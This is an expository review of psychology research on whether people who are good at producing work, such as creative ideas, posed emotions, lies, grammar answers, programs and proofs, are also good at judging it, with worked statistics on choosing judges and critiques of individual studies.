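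The psychologist David Kenny's Social Relations Model deals with this dependence by treating the accuracy of each judgement as the sum of the group's average, the judge's general skill, how easy the other person is to read, and something specific to the pair. Elfenbein, Foo and colleagues (2006), in *Dyadic effects in nonverbal communication*, found that the pair-specific part was about as large as the differences between individuals in perceiving emotion. If each person judged only one partner, their score could therefore depend as much on the pairing as on their own skill. Elfenbein, Foo and colleagues (2010), in *Individual differences in the accuracy of expressing and perceiving nonverbal cues*, used the model in an experiment on posed emotions and found a correlation of 0.43 between skill at expressing emotions and skill at perceiving them.

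### What a correlation is worth when choosing judges

Whether 0.13 or 0.43 is large depends on what someone wants to do with it. Suppose an organisation chooses between two random people and appoints the better producer. If both skills are normally distributed, meaning that they jointly follow the bell curve, the chance that it has also picked the better judge is

½ + arcsin(r) / π

where arcsin is the inverse of the sine function, in radians. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, derived a formula for this probability. The reasoning starts from the gap between the two people on each test. These two gaps also follow a bell curve with correlation r, and the better producer is the better judge whenever both gaps have the same sign. *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) gives an equivalent result for Kendall's tau, which is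 the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It equals 2 × arcsin(r) / π.

If one person is better than another at producing solutions, the chance that they are also better at judging them is 54 percent when r is 0.13 and 64 percent when r is 0.43. For comparison, *The Common Language Effect Size Statistic* uses a correlation of 0.40 between the heights of fathers and sons, which means the taller of two fathers has a 63 percent chance of having the taller son.

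Organisations usually choose from more than two candidates, so it is useful to know how well the top tenth of producers judge. If the correlation is r, people who are one standard deviation above average at producing are, on average, r standard deviations above average at judging. The top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean (the height of the curve at the cut-off, 0.1755, divided by the share selected, 0.1). The top tenth of producers therefore average 1.755 × r standard deviations above the mean as judges.

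| Correlation (r) | Chance that the better producer of two is the better judge | Average evaluation skill of the top tenth of producers, in standard deviations above the mean | Share of all people who are worse judges than that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.13 | 54% | 0.23 | 59% |
| 0.30 | 60% | 0.53 | 70% |
| 0.43 | 64% | 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.70 | 75% | 1.23 | 89% |
| 1 | 100% | 1.755 | 96% |

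A correlation describes an average tendency, so many excellent producers will be ordinary judges. When r is 0.13, about 14 percent of the top tenth of producers are also in the top tenth of judges, compared with 10 percent if the skills were unrelated. When r is 0.43, the share is about 28 percent. The gain in judging skill from selecting good producers also depends on how selective the organisation is. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) distinguishes taking a fixed share of candidates, as in this example, from taking everyone above a fixed score, which can give a different average skill.

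An organisation has to select people using noisy records of what they have produced, but it wants judges who are skilled, not ones who were lucky on a test. Brown and colleagues recommend correcting only for noise in the outcome in cases like this. With the reliabilities assumed earlier, the creativity correlation becomes 0.13 / √0.5, or about 0.18. The top tenth of producers would then average 0.32 standard deviations above the mean in true evaluation skill.

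The organisation could give candidates the evaluation test instead. Reliability is the square of the correlation between people's scores and their true skill, so a test with a reliability of 0.5 correlates with true evaluation skill at √0.5, or about 0.71. The top tenth on this test would average 1.24 standard deviations above the mean in true evaluation skill, almost four times the gain from selecting the best producers. Combining both scores optimally would raise that average only to 1.25.

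Even an unreliable test of evaluation skill can predict that skill better than generation scores do. It does so when its reliability is higher than the square of the correlation between generation scores and true evaluation skill. If that correlation is 0.18, the test's reliability only has to exceed about 0.03, and if it is 0.43, about 0.18. Adding similar questions makes the test more reliable. If 6 questions give a reliability of 0.60, 12 give 0.75 and 24 give about 0.86.

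Some tests might still fail, such as the one that uses clips of adults telling true and invented stories. A test can also be reliable but measure the wrong thing. For example, a candidate who always agrees with the panel will get the same high score every time, even if the panel is wrong.

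## Experiments on creative ideas and pictures

Creativity researchers have run many experiments that score the same people on producing ideas and on judging them. They usually measure production with a test of *divergent thinking*, in which people give as many answers as they can to an open question. They measure judgement by asking people to rate a list of ideas, then comparing the ratings with a panel's or with how rare the ideas are.

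### How a typical experiment works

Guo (2021), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Divergent Thinking and Evaluative Skill*, tested 341 American and 345 Chinese university students. The students first listed uses for a chair and for a rope, with no time limit. *Fluency* was the number of relevant ideas a student gave, and *originality* was the number of those ideas that fewer than 10 percent of students in the same country gave. In three other tests that worked the same way, the students said what an abstract drawing could be, named things that are square or move on wheels, and imagined what would happen if, for example, people no longer needed food.

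The students then judged uses for an umbrella and a book that other people had listed in earlier studies. The objects were new so that listing uses wouldn't serve as practice for judging them. Each object had two uses that more than 15 percent of the earlier participants had listed, two that between 5 and 15 percent had listed, and two that fewer than 5 percent had listed. The students estimated how many people out of ten could think of each use. If 4 percent of people had listed a use and a student answered four out of ten, or 40 percent, her error was 36 percentage points. Students with smaller average errors counted as better judges.

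Counting how many people gave an idea lets researchers check judgements of its rarity, but not of its creativity, because some uses for an umbrella are rare because they are useless. Researchers measuring judgements of creativity therefore often compare them with a panel's ratings.

Researchers also disagree about how to turn ratings into a score. Guo describes five methods.

| Method | What earns a good score | Weakness |
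|---|---|---|
| Top choice | Picking as best an idea that the panel also rates highly | Ignores how the person judges the other ideas |
| Hit rate | Labelling many ideas correctly as creative or ordinary | Depends on how readily the person calls ideas creative |
| Average error | Giving ratings close to the standard | Penalises someone who ranks the ideas perfectly but rates them all too high |
| Correlation with the standard | Giving higher ratings where the standard is higher | Misses a tendency to rate everything too high or too low |
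| Sorting | Sorting ideas correctly into creative, common and inappropriate | Covers only a selected set of ideas |

Confidence and *convergent thinking* are both easy to mistake for evaluation skill. *Looking beyond the generation of creative ideas* reports that people's confidence in their ability to evaluate ideas predicts creative outcomes, but people can be confident and wrong. Psychologists test convergent thinking with problems that have a single correct answer. Rawlings, Chetwynd-Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Divergent thinking is linked with convergent thinking; implications for models of creativity*, found that people who are better at divergent thinking also tend to be better at convergent thinking. But people who take a convergent-thinking test usually have to find the answer themselves, so this finding mostly links two kinds of production. Guo cites three earlier studies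 in which accuracy at judging ideas did not correlate significantly with convergent or critical thinking.

### The average correlation

The correlation of 0.13 used in the earlier calculations comes from the meta-analysis by Guo and colleagues, which combines 96 correlations from 20 studies of 3,019 people. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.07 to 0.20. Each study contributed almost five correlations on average, and correlations from the same people tend to be similar. Guo and colleagues therefore used a three-level model, which separates differences within studies from differences between them instead of treating every correlation as independent.

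People who are good at producing ideas are slightly better than others at judging them. If the true correlation is 0.07, the better producer of two people will be the better judge 52 percent of the time, and if it is 0.20, 56 percent. Noise in the tests probably makes the correlation look somewhat weaker than it is. But if researchers are more likely to publish positive results than null ones, the true average is lower than the published one.

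The interval only describes uncertainty about the average, and the correlation in a particular experiment may be well outside it. Guo and colleagues found that the relation was weaker when the production test asked for uses of an object, but stronger when the ideas people judged were uses. It was also stronger when people rated their own ideas than when they rated other people's. The average of 0.13 includes both kinds of rating, so the correlation for judging other people's ideas, which is the one that matters for choosing a reviewer, is presumably lower.

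The correlation may depend on the task partly because evaluation skill does too. In Guo's experiment, American students who judged uses for an umbrella accurately also tended to judge uses for a book accurately, with a correlation of 0.64. But the correlation was only 0.18 between accuracy at judging interpretations of one of the drawings and accuracy at judging examples of things that make a noise. A statistical model with a separate skill for each of the four kinds of idea fitted the scores much better than a model with one general skill. *Evaluative skill in the creative process* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) also found that evaluation skill was specific to the task, in both countries.

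### Why the experiments disagree

Individual experiments have found positive, negative and null relations between producing and judging ideas, even when everyone was judging other people's ideas. Benedek, Nordtvedt and colleagues (2016) found a clearly positive relation in *Assessment of creativity evaluation skills*, using a test they developed for people applying to train as teachers. Applicants sort 72 ideas into common, inappropriate and creative ones. People who sorted the ideas more accurately also did better at divergent thinking, had achieved more in creative activities and were more intelligent. If more intelligent people also produce better ideas, general ability could account for some of the link.

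Guo found mostly the opposite. American students who produced more ideas were generally less accurate at judging drawings and uses for objects, though they were more accurate at judging examples of things that are round or make a noise. Chinese students who produced more ideas were also generally less accurate, without that exception. The results were similar when Guo counted only original ideas, but this was hardly a separate test, because students who gave more ideas also gave more original ones (the correlations were between 0.64 and 0.92). So we can't tell from this experiment whether judging is more closely related to the quality of people's ideas than to the quantity, as it should be if people evaluate ideas while producing them.

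Guo also summarizes several earlier experiments. The table adds how each one scored people's judgements.

| Experiment | Who judged | Scoring method | Relation between producing ideas and judging other people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benedek and colleagues | Prospective teachers | Sorting | Positive |
| Runco and Vega (1990) | Parents and teachers | Correlation with the standard | Positive |
| Runco (1991) | Children | Correlation with the standard | Positive |
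| Runco and Smith (1992) | University students | Hit rate | None |
| Charles and Runco (2001) | Children | Correlation with the standard | None |
| Grohman and colleagues (2006) | High-school students | Average error | Negative |
| Guo | University students | Average error | Mostly negative |

Both negative results come from experiments that used average error. Seven experiments are too few to show that the scoring method is responsible, especially as the participants ranged from children to teachers. But there is good reason to suspect it, because average error can fail to measure whether people can tell rare ideas from common ones.

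Suppose 4 percent of people gave one idea and 30 percent gave another. One student estimates 50 percent for the rare idea and 70 percent for the common one, so her errors are 46 and 40 points. A second student estimates 70 percent for the rare idea and 50 percent for the common one, so his errors are 66 and 20 points. Both have an average error of 43 points, although only the first student put the ideas in the right order. When someone overestimates how common every idea is, the average error equals the average estimate minus the average true figure, so it depends on how high the estimates are overall and not on their order.

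Guo's students do seem to have overestimated heavily. Their average errors were about 47 points in the United States and 50 in China. A student who answered "one out of ten" for every idea would have been off by less than 10 points on the rarest ideas and by no more than 5 on the middle ones. Even if every earlier participant had given both common ideas, which is very unlikely, her average error would have been at most 35 points, lower than the average in either country.

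This could explain why fluent students did worse. Someone who thinks of ideas easily may assume that other people do too, and so give higher estimates. The question may have encouraged this, because it asked how many people *can* give an idea, while the estimates were scored against how many people had given it. A fluent student could be right that most people can think of a use for an umbrella, but her high estimate would count as poor judgement if few of them had listed it. Scoring the same estimates by their correlation with the true figures would show whether fluent students were really worse at telling rare ideas from common ones.

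The scores were fairly consistent, with reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.78 for each kind of idea, but a tendency to give high estimates would also produce consistent scores. Benedek and colleagues also found that people generally tended to underestimate how creative ideas were. People with greater openness, intelligence and language competence tended to judge ideas better, partly because they underestimated them less. So even in the experiment with a positive result, some of what looks like skill at recognising creative ideas may be readiness to call ideas creative.

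### People's own ideas

Two of the experiments in the table also asked people to judge their own ideas, and the results differed from those for other people's ideas. Guo reports that Runco and Smith found a positive relation for people's own ideas but none for other people's. In Grohman and colleagues' experiment, the students with the highest divergent-thinking scores judged their own ideas more accurately than those with the lowest, but the relation was negative for other people's ideas.

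Guo suggests that people understand how they came up with their ideas, which is a plausible reason why good producers would judge their own ideas better. For example, a student who remembers seeing someone prop a door open with a book knows that this use isn't new, while someone else reading the same idea has to guess. This knowledge doesn't help a person hired to check other people's work.

The scoring alone can also produce a positive relation between having good ideas and judging them well. If two students each give all their own ideas 4 out of 5, the student whose ideas the panel also rates at about 4 will look like a better judge than the student whose ideas the panel rates at 2.

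A fairer test is whether people rate their own better ideas above their worse ones. Silvia's experiment comes close to this, because his students had to pick out their best ideas and couldn't rate them all highly. However, this choice is easier for a student with one brilliant idea and nine dull ones than for a student with ten good ideas.

### Expert and novice judges of pictures

Another approach is to compare judges who have experience producing something with judges who don't. In *The effect of expertise on the creation and evaluation of visual compositions*, Mutter and Hübner (2024) gave people, mostly students, seven black discs of different sizes to arrange on a white square. In one experiment, 89 people tried to make the most beautiful picture they could, and 54 people, including 36 of the makers, rated the results. In the other, 58 people tried to make the most creative picture they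 could, and 50 different people rated the 55 pictures whose makers had reported their expertise. Mutter and Hübner asked everyone to rate their experience in art and design on a four-point scale, from almost none to being an artist or designer.

In the creativity experiment, the 12 raters who called themselves artists or designers tended to give higher ratings to pictures by more expert makers. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores instead of their exact size, was 0.24. The 16 raters with almost no experience tended to prefer pictures by less expert makers (-0.35), as did raters with very little experience (-0.28). The artists and designers also rated much more harshly, averaging 28 on a scale from 1 to 100, while the other groups averaged between 41 and 44.

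The evidence is weaker for the experts than for the novices. Mutter and Hübner used a one-sided test for the experts, which considers only a relation in the expected direction, and obtained a p-value of 0.041. Judging by their figures, they used a two-sided test for the novices. The same test would give about 0.08 for the experts, which would not usually count as significant. Only 10 of the 55 makers were experts, so a few pictures could have had a large effect.

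In the experiment where people set out to make something beautiful, the ratings had almost no relation to the maker's expertise (-0.01), and an expert made only one of the five winning pictures. All five showed discs lined up by size. Experts and complete novices also agreed moderately well about which pictures were beautiful, with a correlation of 0.49 between their average ratings. But in the second experiment, where people rated each picture for both creativity and beauty, the experts' beauty ratings didn't match the novices' ratings, and the experts hardly agreed with one another.

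Mutter and Hübner did not test whether people who make creative pictures are the best judges of them. They compared groups, and in the creativity experiment different people made and rated the pictures, so nobody had a score for both skills. They also relied on people's own reports of their expertise and assumed that expertise reflected creativity, though an experienced designer can still make uncreative pictures.

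The choice of standard matters just as much. Expert raters looked good because their ratings rose with the maker's expertise, but they could have been recognising a style that design schools teach, since makers and raters came from the same institutions. If Mutter and Hübner had scored everyone against the novices' average rating, the experts would have looked like poor judges, because the two groups' creativity ratings had no significant correlation (-0.17). The same problem arises with poetry. *Using Creativity Levels as a Criterion for Raters Selection in Creativity Assessment* (Yin, Hazeri and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study in which 10 experts and 106 non-experts rated 205 poems, and the two groups' ratings correlated at only 0.21.

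Yin and colleagues asked 90 Chinese designers to rate six drawings and then fill in questionnaires about their creativity. Designers who scored differently on one of the questionnaires, about how they think when creating, also rated the drawings differently on several criteria. Yin and colleagues suggest that organisers could choose raters by their creativity. But they had no standard to check the ratings against, so the more creative designers might have been better judges, worse judges, or more generous.

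Mutter and Hübner's beauty experiment offers a little evidence about whether making something changes how people judge it. They compared 18 raters who had made a picture with 18 who hadn't, matching the groups as closely as possible on expertise. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.86. However, arranging seven discs once is very little practice, and agreement between the groups doesn't show that either was accurate.

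### Training in producing and judging ideas

If producing and judging ideas depend on different abilities, training might improve one without improving the other. *Fostering university students' idea generation and idea evaluation skills* (2020) describes an experiment that measured both skills before and after a ten-hour creativity course. All 51 Dutch undergraduates took the course, some in the first semester and others in the second, so each group could serve as a comparison for the other. The students listed unusual uses for objects and rated ideas for originality and feasibility, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts in the subject. After the course, the students did not produce significantly more ideas or more varied ones, and their ratings were no closer to the experts'. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a small gain in either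 skill.

Training people to judge ideas has also had disappointing results. In *Training Idea Evaluation*, French (2021) gave people three tasks in which they chose the most effective solution to a problem from a list. After the first task, one group received a short explanation of quality and originality, another received the explanation with examples and feedback on their answers, and a third received nothing. The groups did not differ significantly. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, significantly predicted how well people chose, but divergent-thinking scores did not. This fits the idea that judging a list of solutions depends more on comparing them carefully than on being inventive.

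Licuanan, Dailey and Mumford (2007), in *Idea evaluation*, had more success without giving people any practice in producing ideas. They asked 181 undergraduates to imagine being managers at an advertising agency. The students read emails from six teams planning campaigns for a health club or for spring-break holidays, then rated how original each team's idea was. A psychologist had written the ideas to be low, medium or high in originality, and three other psychologists had confirmed the levels, giving average ratings of 1.2, 3.3 and 4.7 out of 5. Prompting the students to analyse the originality of the ideas reduced their errors in judging the most original ones. So did encouraging them to consider how the teams worked together.

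This seems to show that people can become better judges without becoming better producers. One reason for doubt is that the prompt may only have made the students more generous. Licuanan and colleagues expected people to underestimate highly original ideas, so more generous ratings would also have reduced those errors. To rule this out, one would need to check that the students still gave low ratings to unoriginal ideas.

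The emails also contained clues to the right ratings. Half of the students had spent an hour and a half studying how creative teams behave, for example by giving their members more freedom. Licuanan and colleagues had written the emails so that the teams with the most original ideas behaved this way. A student could therefore have given the right rating by noticing how a team worked, without judging its idea.

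Reports that creativity training works also need some caution. In a meta-analysis of 169 training studies from five decades, Sio points out that earlier reviews overlooked publication bias and the effect of poor study quality. Training might therefore improve people's ideas less than the published results suggest, and its effect on their judgement needs a separate test.

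## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Creativity experiments mostly rely on a panel's opinion, but other tasks have a known answer. For example, a researcher who asks someone to look frightened knows which emotion viewers should name, and one who hides a fault in a program knows where it is. Several experiments with such tasks have found a stronger link between producing and judging than the average of 0.13 for creative ideas. Others have found no link, and comparing the two sets of results gives some idea of where the link comes from.

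### Showing and reading emotions

In a typical experiment on emotions, a participant gets a word such as "disgust" and tries to show that emotion with her face or voice, while other people guess the emotion. Her generation score is how often they guess correctly, and her evaluation score is how often she correctly guesses other people's emotions. By 2010 researchers had been correlating these scores for about six decades, and the correlations ranged from -0.80 to 0.64. Nearly all of these results fit some theory, since some theories predicted that people who are good at showing emotions would be good at recognizing them, some that they would be bad at it, and some that the two skills would be unrelated.

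Elfenbein and Eisenkraft combined 40 of these results and found that better senders tended to be better readers when participants displayed an emotion deliberately. The correlation was zero when the displays were spontaneous, like the face someone makes while watching a film, and when a study mixed the two kinds. Geiger, Olderbak and Wilhelm (2024), in *Show Me What You Got*, give the average correlation for deliberate displays as 0.19, which means that the better sender of two people is the better reader 56 percent of the time.

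Someone watching a sad film alone has no reason to convey anything, so a score for her facial expressions reflects how expressive she usually is, not how well she can meet a target. Geiger and colleagues class genuine expressions and automatic mimicry as typical behaviour. They class exaggerating a feeling, hiding it, masking it with another, and posing an emotion one doesn't feel as abilities, because people can try their best at them. The delivery firm would have the same problem if it scored planners on the routes they take to work, since some may choose a route simply because they enjoy it.

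If this is right, the zero correlation for spontaneous displays is little evidence of whether generation skill goes with evaluation skill, because those studies never measured generation skill. It does show that being naturally expressive doesn't make someone good at reading others. Alternatively, spontaneous faces may be so hard to read that the scores are mostly luck, which would also push the correlation towards zero. The meta-analysis compares different studies with each other, so it can't easily separate these explanations.

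The correlation of 0.43 that Elfenbein and colleagues found in their round-robin experiment on posed emotions is much higher than the 0.19 found in older studies. Unusually, the researchers tried to make participants feel each emotion before showing it. They also report a figure of 0.51 with the symbol ρ, which researchers usually reserve for a correlation corrected for measurement error. If 0.51 is the true correlation for deliberate displays in general, the tests in the older studies would need an average reliability of about 0.37 for measurement error alone to reduce it to 0.19. That reliability is so low that measurement error is probably not the whole explanation.

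The participants may have differed too, and a single experiment can land well above the average by chance.

Shared taste is also a problem when other people score the poses, because those who share the group's idea of what fear looks like will do well at both posing and reading. Geiger and colleagues replaced the viewers with software that scores facial expressions. In three studies, with 237, 141 and 123 people, participants either produced an expression from an emotion word or copied one from a picture. People who posed emotions well also did better on tests of reading other people. The relation was moderate to strong overall, though weaker than expected in the third study. It isn't directly comparable with 0.19, because it was calculated from what several tests have in common, which removes much of the noise. The software may also give higher scores to textbook expressions of the six basic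 emotions it detects, so people with conventional ideas about faces may still have some advantage.

Posing was only weakly related to general cognitive ability in these studies, so it is unlikely that people do well at both tasks simply because they are clever. If general ability correlates at 0.2 with posing and 0.5 with reading, it accounts for a correlation of only 0.10 between them. Knowledge of what particular expressions look like is a more plausible explanation. It would also explain why, as Geiger and colleagues note, earlier research found a stronger link for faces and bodies than for voices.

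Illness can affect both skills at once. *Facial Emotion Recognition and Expression in Parkinson's Disease* reports a correlation of 0.39 between expressing and recognising emotions when patients and healthy people are analysed together. Pooling the groups can itself create a correlation if the patients are worse at both tasks. Among the patients alone the correlation was 0.48, but it was not significant among the healthy participants. The correlation among patients may arise because those with more advanced disease have lost more of both abilities, in which case it is weak evidence about differences between healthy people.

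### Telling and detecting lies

Wright, Berry and Bird (2012), in *You can't kid a kidder*, use Frank Abagnale, a confidence trickster who became a fraud consultant to the FBI, to illustrate the common assumption that people who are good at breaking the law are good at noticing when others break it. In their experiment, described earlier, 51 people in small groups took turns defending real or false opinions. The correlation between skill at lying and skill at detecting lies was 0.35. At that correlation, the better liar of two people would be the better detector 61 percent of the time. With so few people, the correlation is imprecise, and a standard 95 percent interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.57.

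The participants were strangers and competed for two prizes of £50, one for the most credible speaker and one for the most accurate judge. Each made 10 or 20 statements, half of them lies. Judges were right 54 percent of the time, about the usual figure in research on lying. A speaker's score depends on whether listeners can tell her lies from her true statements, so someone who always sounds shifty can do well, as can someone whose lies everyone believes. The prize for credibility gave speakers a reason to be convincing when telling the truth as well.

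Wright and colleagues found no significant relation between either skill and intelligence, and suggest that there is a separate ability for deception. None of the correlations exceeded 0.184, but only 31 of the participants took the intelligence test. With so few people, a true correlation of 0.3 would produce an observed one of 0.184 or less about a quarter of the time. But even if intelligence correlated at 0.3 with both skills, it would explain a correlation of only 0.09 between them. So the experiment doesn't rule out a role for intelligence, but it does suggest that intelligence isn't the whole explanation. The evidence about emotional ability is weaker because it comes from self-report questionnaires.

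Two earlier experiments, from 1979 and 1986, found no significant relation between how well people lie and how well they detect lies, although the later one came close. Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015) therefore repeated their own experiment with 75 new people, in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*. The correlation was 0.47, with an interval from about 0.27 to 0.63. They suggest that the earlier experiments found no significant relation because participants never interacted, and the skill may work best face to face. This is plausible, but the experiments differed in other ways too. Giving the same people both a live and a recorded version would test this explanation better.

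Hesitation may partly explain the link between the two skills. In the 2015 experiment, people took an average of 4.1 seconds to start a true statement and 5.5 seconds to start a lie. Speakers whose delay grew less when they lied were harder to catch. In a simple version of the shared-knowledge account, someone who knows that liars hesitate can answer quickly when she lies and listen for pauses when others speak. But neither experiment established that the best judges were the ones who paid attention to pauses.

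Wright and colleagues prefer to explain the link between lying well and detecting lies well by practice. People who considered lying more acceptable were better liars (r = 0.25), perhaps because they lie more often. If practice at lying also taught people to detect lies, those people should have been better detectors too, but they weren't (r = -0.02). Practice may help people lie, but this result doesn't support the idea that it explains the link.

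#### How much the judges really differed

The judges in the 2015 experiment were right 51.5 percent of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. Some people could still be good at the task if others were unusually bad at it, so the spread of the scores matters more than the average. Each person judged 64 statements. If everyone had guessed independently each time, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about 6 percentage points, but it was 9.4. At first sight, the judges differed by more than luck would produce.

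The design offers another explanation. Every speaker argued both sides of all eight topics, one side sincerely and the other not. A judge who remembered calling a speaker's defence of nuclear power sincere could call the same speaker's attack on it a lie. She would then get both right or both wrong, so her 64 judgements would amount to 32 guesses. If everyone did this consistently, luck alone would give a standard deviation of 8.8 points, nearly as large as the actual one. People probably didn't remember every statement, so the effective number of guesses was likely between 32 and 64.

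Each judge also heard only four other speakers. Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021), in *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size*, argue that experiments on lie detection need many speakers and many judgements more than they need many judges. One very bad liar in a group raises everyone else's detection score. Random grouping should keep such accidents from biasing the correlation in either direction on average, but they make the result less certain than the intervals above suggest. The analysis of 45,000 judgements found almost no difference in accuracy between judges, which is another reason to doubt that detection skill varies enough to correlate much with skill at lying.

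#### The same task in a prison

A different research group, Turi and colleagues, has since used the task in Romania with 60 members of the public and 80 inmates of a maximum-security prison, tested in groups of six (reported in Dolan, 2025, *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals*). Among the public, better liars were again better at detecting lies, though the researchers describe the link as not particularly strong. They found no significant link among the prisoners. An experiment with 80 people would detect a correlation of 0.35 about nine times out of ten, so the null result probably isn't just due to the size of the group.

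The prisoners were also less accurate judges than the public. This counts against the view that experience with deception makes people good at spotting it, although prisoners who had reoffended did slightly better than the others. Prisoners who were more aggressive or had trouble identifying their own feelings detected fewer lies. Perhaps such traits interfere with judging more than with lying, which would weaken the link between the two skills. A correlation found among volunteers can fail to appear in a group with a different history, so it may not hold for former fraudsters whom a recruiter hires.

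In all of these experiments, researchers told people when to lie. Critics object that this leaves out the decision to deceive, and that with only small prizes to win, the stakes were much lower than in a criminal trial. Wright and colleagues reply that most everyday lies are minor, and that people who can choose when to lie will pick topics on which they expect to succeed. Telling people to lie also sets their goal for them, so the experiments measure how well people mislead others and notice being misled, but not how well they judge whether a lie is worth telling.

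### Grading other people's answers

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) is best known for showing that people who do badly on a test tend to overestimate how well they did. Participants in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic scored at the 12th percentile on average, but placed themselves at the 62nd. The paper also reports a less famous result about judging other people, which is more relevant to choosing a reviewer.

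Kruger and Dunning gave 84 Cornell students a 20-question grammar test. Each question underlined part of a sentence, and the student had to leave it alone or choose a better wording. A few weeks later, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter came back and graded five other students' tests without an answer key. The correlation between the grades a student gave and the true scores averaged 0.66 in the top group and 0.37 in the bottom group. The bottom group's grades were off by a total of 17.4 points across the five tests, compared with 9.2 for the top group.

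These correlations measure how well each person graded, not how closely grammar skill and grading skill are related. We can estimate that relation by comparing the two groups, which differed by about 0.7 standard deviations in grading accuracy. The top and bottom quarters of a bell curve are about 2.5 standard deviations apart, so one standard deviation of grammar skill went with roughly 0.27 standard deviations of grading skill, and the correlation among students in general would be about 0.27. Comparing only the extremes makes the relation look stronger than it is.

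#### The statistical criticisms

Most criticism of the paper concerns self-assessment. If nobody had any idea how good they were and everyone guessed the 62nd percentile, people in the bottom quarter, whose average is the 12.5th percentile, would overestimate themselves by about 50 points, and people in the top quarter would underestimate themselves by about 25. This would look very like the famous result, even though the weak performers knew no less about themselves than the strong ones. Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?*, argued that the pattern comes largely from noisy tests and people's general tendency to think they are above average. Some people land in the bottom quarter through bad luck, which makes their self-estimates look too high.

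In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is (Mostly) a Statistical Artefact*, Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) tested whether weak performers really have less insight into their own ability. They had 929 people estimate their own intelligence and take an intelligence test. If low scorers have less insight, their estimates should be more scattered around the general trend than those of high scorers. The researchers found little sign of this.

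These criticisms mostly don't apply to the grading result. A student's grading score depends on how her marks compare with other people's true scores, not on her own test score. Noise in the first test would also have made the two groups look more alike, since students who were in the bottom quarter only because they had a bad day would have graded fairly well later. But there were only 36 graders, and a correlation across five tests is a very rough measure of how well someone grades.

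The grammar test was also close to a judging test, because choosing the best of five wordings requires a student to evaluate wordings, much as the delivery firm's planners choose among ten routes. When she grades someone else's test, she answers the same kind of question again and checks whether the other student agrees. Students who know more grammar should therefore grade better. This makes the experiment a good demonstration that shared knowledge can connect two tasks, but a poor guide to whether someone who writes well would be good at judging an essay.

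In another experiment in the paper, students solved logic problems that asked which cards they would need to turn over to test a rule, and half of them then received a short lesson in how to solve such problems. Afterwards the weakest students in that half were much better at saying which of their earlier answers had been right. Learning to produce solutions seems to have helped them judge solutions. However, these students had got almost everything wrong, so merely losing confidence would have made their judgements more accurate.

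### Writing and debugging programs

Debugging requires more than judgement, because someone who finds an error in a program must also correct it. But both skills have a fairly clear standard, because a researcher who plants the errors knows exactly where they are and can run tests on the repaired program.

*Debugging* describes interviews with 21 students in their second programming course, at seven colleges and universities, who did a programming task and a debugging task. Most of the good debuggers were good programmers, but some good programmers did badly at debugging. The students found 70 percent of the errors and fixed 97 percent of those they found. Their main difficulty was therefore finding the errors, so the task tests evaluation skill better than the definition of debugging might suggest.

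Michaeli and Romeike, in *Current Status and Perspectives of Debugging in the K12 Classroom*, cite three studies for the same one-way pattern and conclude that debugging is distinct from general programming skill. Gale (2025), in *An Investigation Into Secondary School Students’ Debugging Behaviour in Python*, repeats the claim more cautiously, saying that some studies suggest it.

The pattern doesn't show that one needs to be a good programmer to be a good debugger, as two invented classes of 100 students illustrate. In both classes, 60 students are good programmers and 30 are good debuggers.

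| | Class where the skills are unrelated | Class where every good debugger is a good programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Good at both | 18 | 30 |
| Good only at programming | 42 | 30 |
| Good only at debugging | 12 | 0 |
| Good at neither | 28 | 40 |
| Share of good debuggers who are good programmers | 60% | 100% |
| Share of good programmers who are good debuggers | 30% | 50% |
| Correlation (r) | 0 | 0.53 |

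In both classes, most good debuggers are good programmers, but most or many good programmers are not good debuggers. This asymmetry arises only because more students count as good programmers than as good debuggers, which depends on where the researcher draws the line for each skill. To find out whether the skills are related, one has to compare the share of good programmers among the good debuggers with the share in the whole class. In the first class both shares are 60 percent, so the skills are unrelated.

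In the other class, the relation really does run one way. No weak programmer can debug, but r is only 0.53 because half of the good programmers can't debug either. The correlation also doesn't show that weak programmers are certain to be poor debuggers, while strong ones are equally likely to be good or poor. Someone recruiting debuggers from this class could safely rule out the weak programmers but would still need to test the strong ones. In the class where the skills are unrelated, ruling out the weak programmers would exclude 12 of the 30 good debuggers.

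There are reasons to expect something like a one-way relation in practice. According to research that Michaeli and Romeike summarize, debugging can require knowing the programming language, what the program does and is supposed to do, and common errors and how to track them down. A good programmer already has some of this knowledge but may lack the rest. In one experiment they describe, students who received written debugging hints made as many errors as other students but removed significantly more of them. So it seems possible to improve people's checking without improving their first attempts.

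Teaching may also explain part of the pattern. Michaeli and Romeike interviewed 12 experienced German teachers and found that none taught lessons specifically on debugging. They mostly hurried from one student's computer to another, helping with whatever had gone wrong. If schools teach students to write programs but leave them to pick up debugging on their own, many students will be good only at writing. The two skills might be more strongly correlated among people who had practised both.

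Who wrote the program also matters. Someone debugging a stranger's code first has to work out what it is meant to do, and in research that Michaeli and Romeike cite, people used different strategies for debugging their own code and other people's. We would expect this if people can stick to what they know when producing a solution but not when judging one.

### Writing and checking proofs

Mathematical proofs are an attractive way to compare the two skills because a proof is either valid or not. Healy and Hoyles (2000), in *A Study of Proof Conceptions in Algebra*, surveyed about 2,500 high-attaining students aged 14 and 15. The students assessed several arguments for a statement about numbers, such as that adding two even numbers always gives an even number. They picked the argument closest to what they would write and the one they thought would get the best mark, and they wrote proofs of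 their own.

Most of the proofs the students wrote consisted of examples. A student would check that the statement held for a few numbers and stop there, which doesn't prove it for the rest. Most students knew this, so they could recognise a fault in a type of argument and still use it, presumably because they couldn't think of anything better. They also thought that arguments using algebra would get the best marks, even though they found other arguments more convincing and would choose others for themselves. So a student who correctly predicts which proof a teacher will reward may be judging by its appearance.

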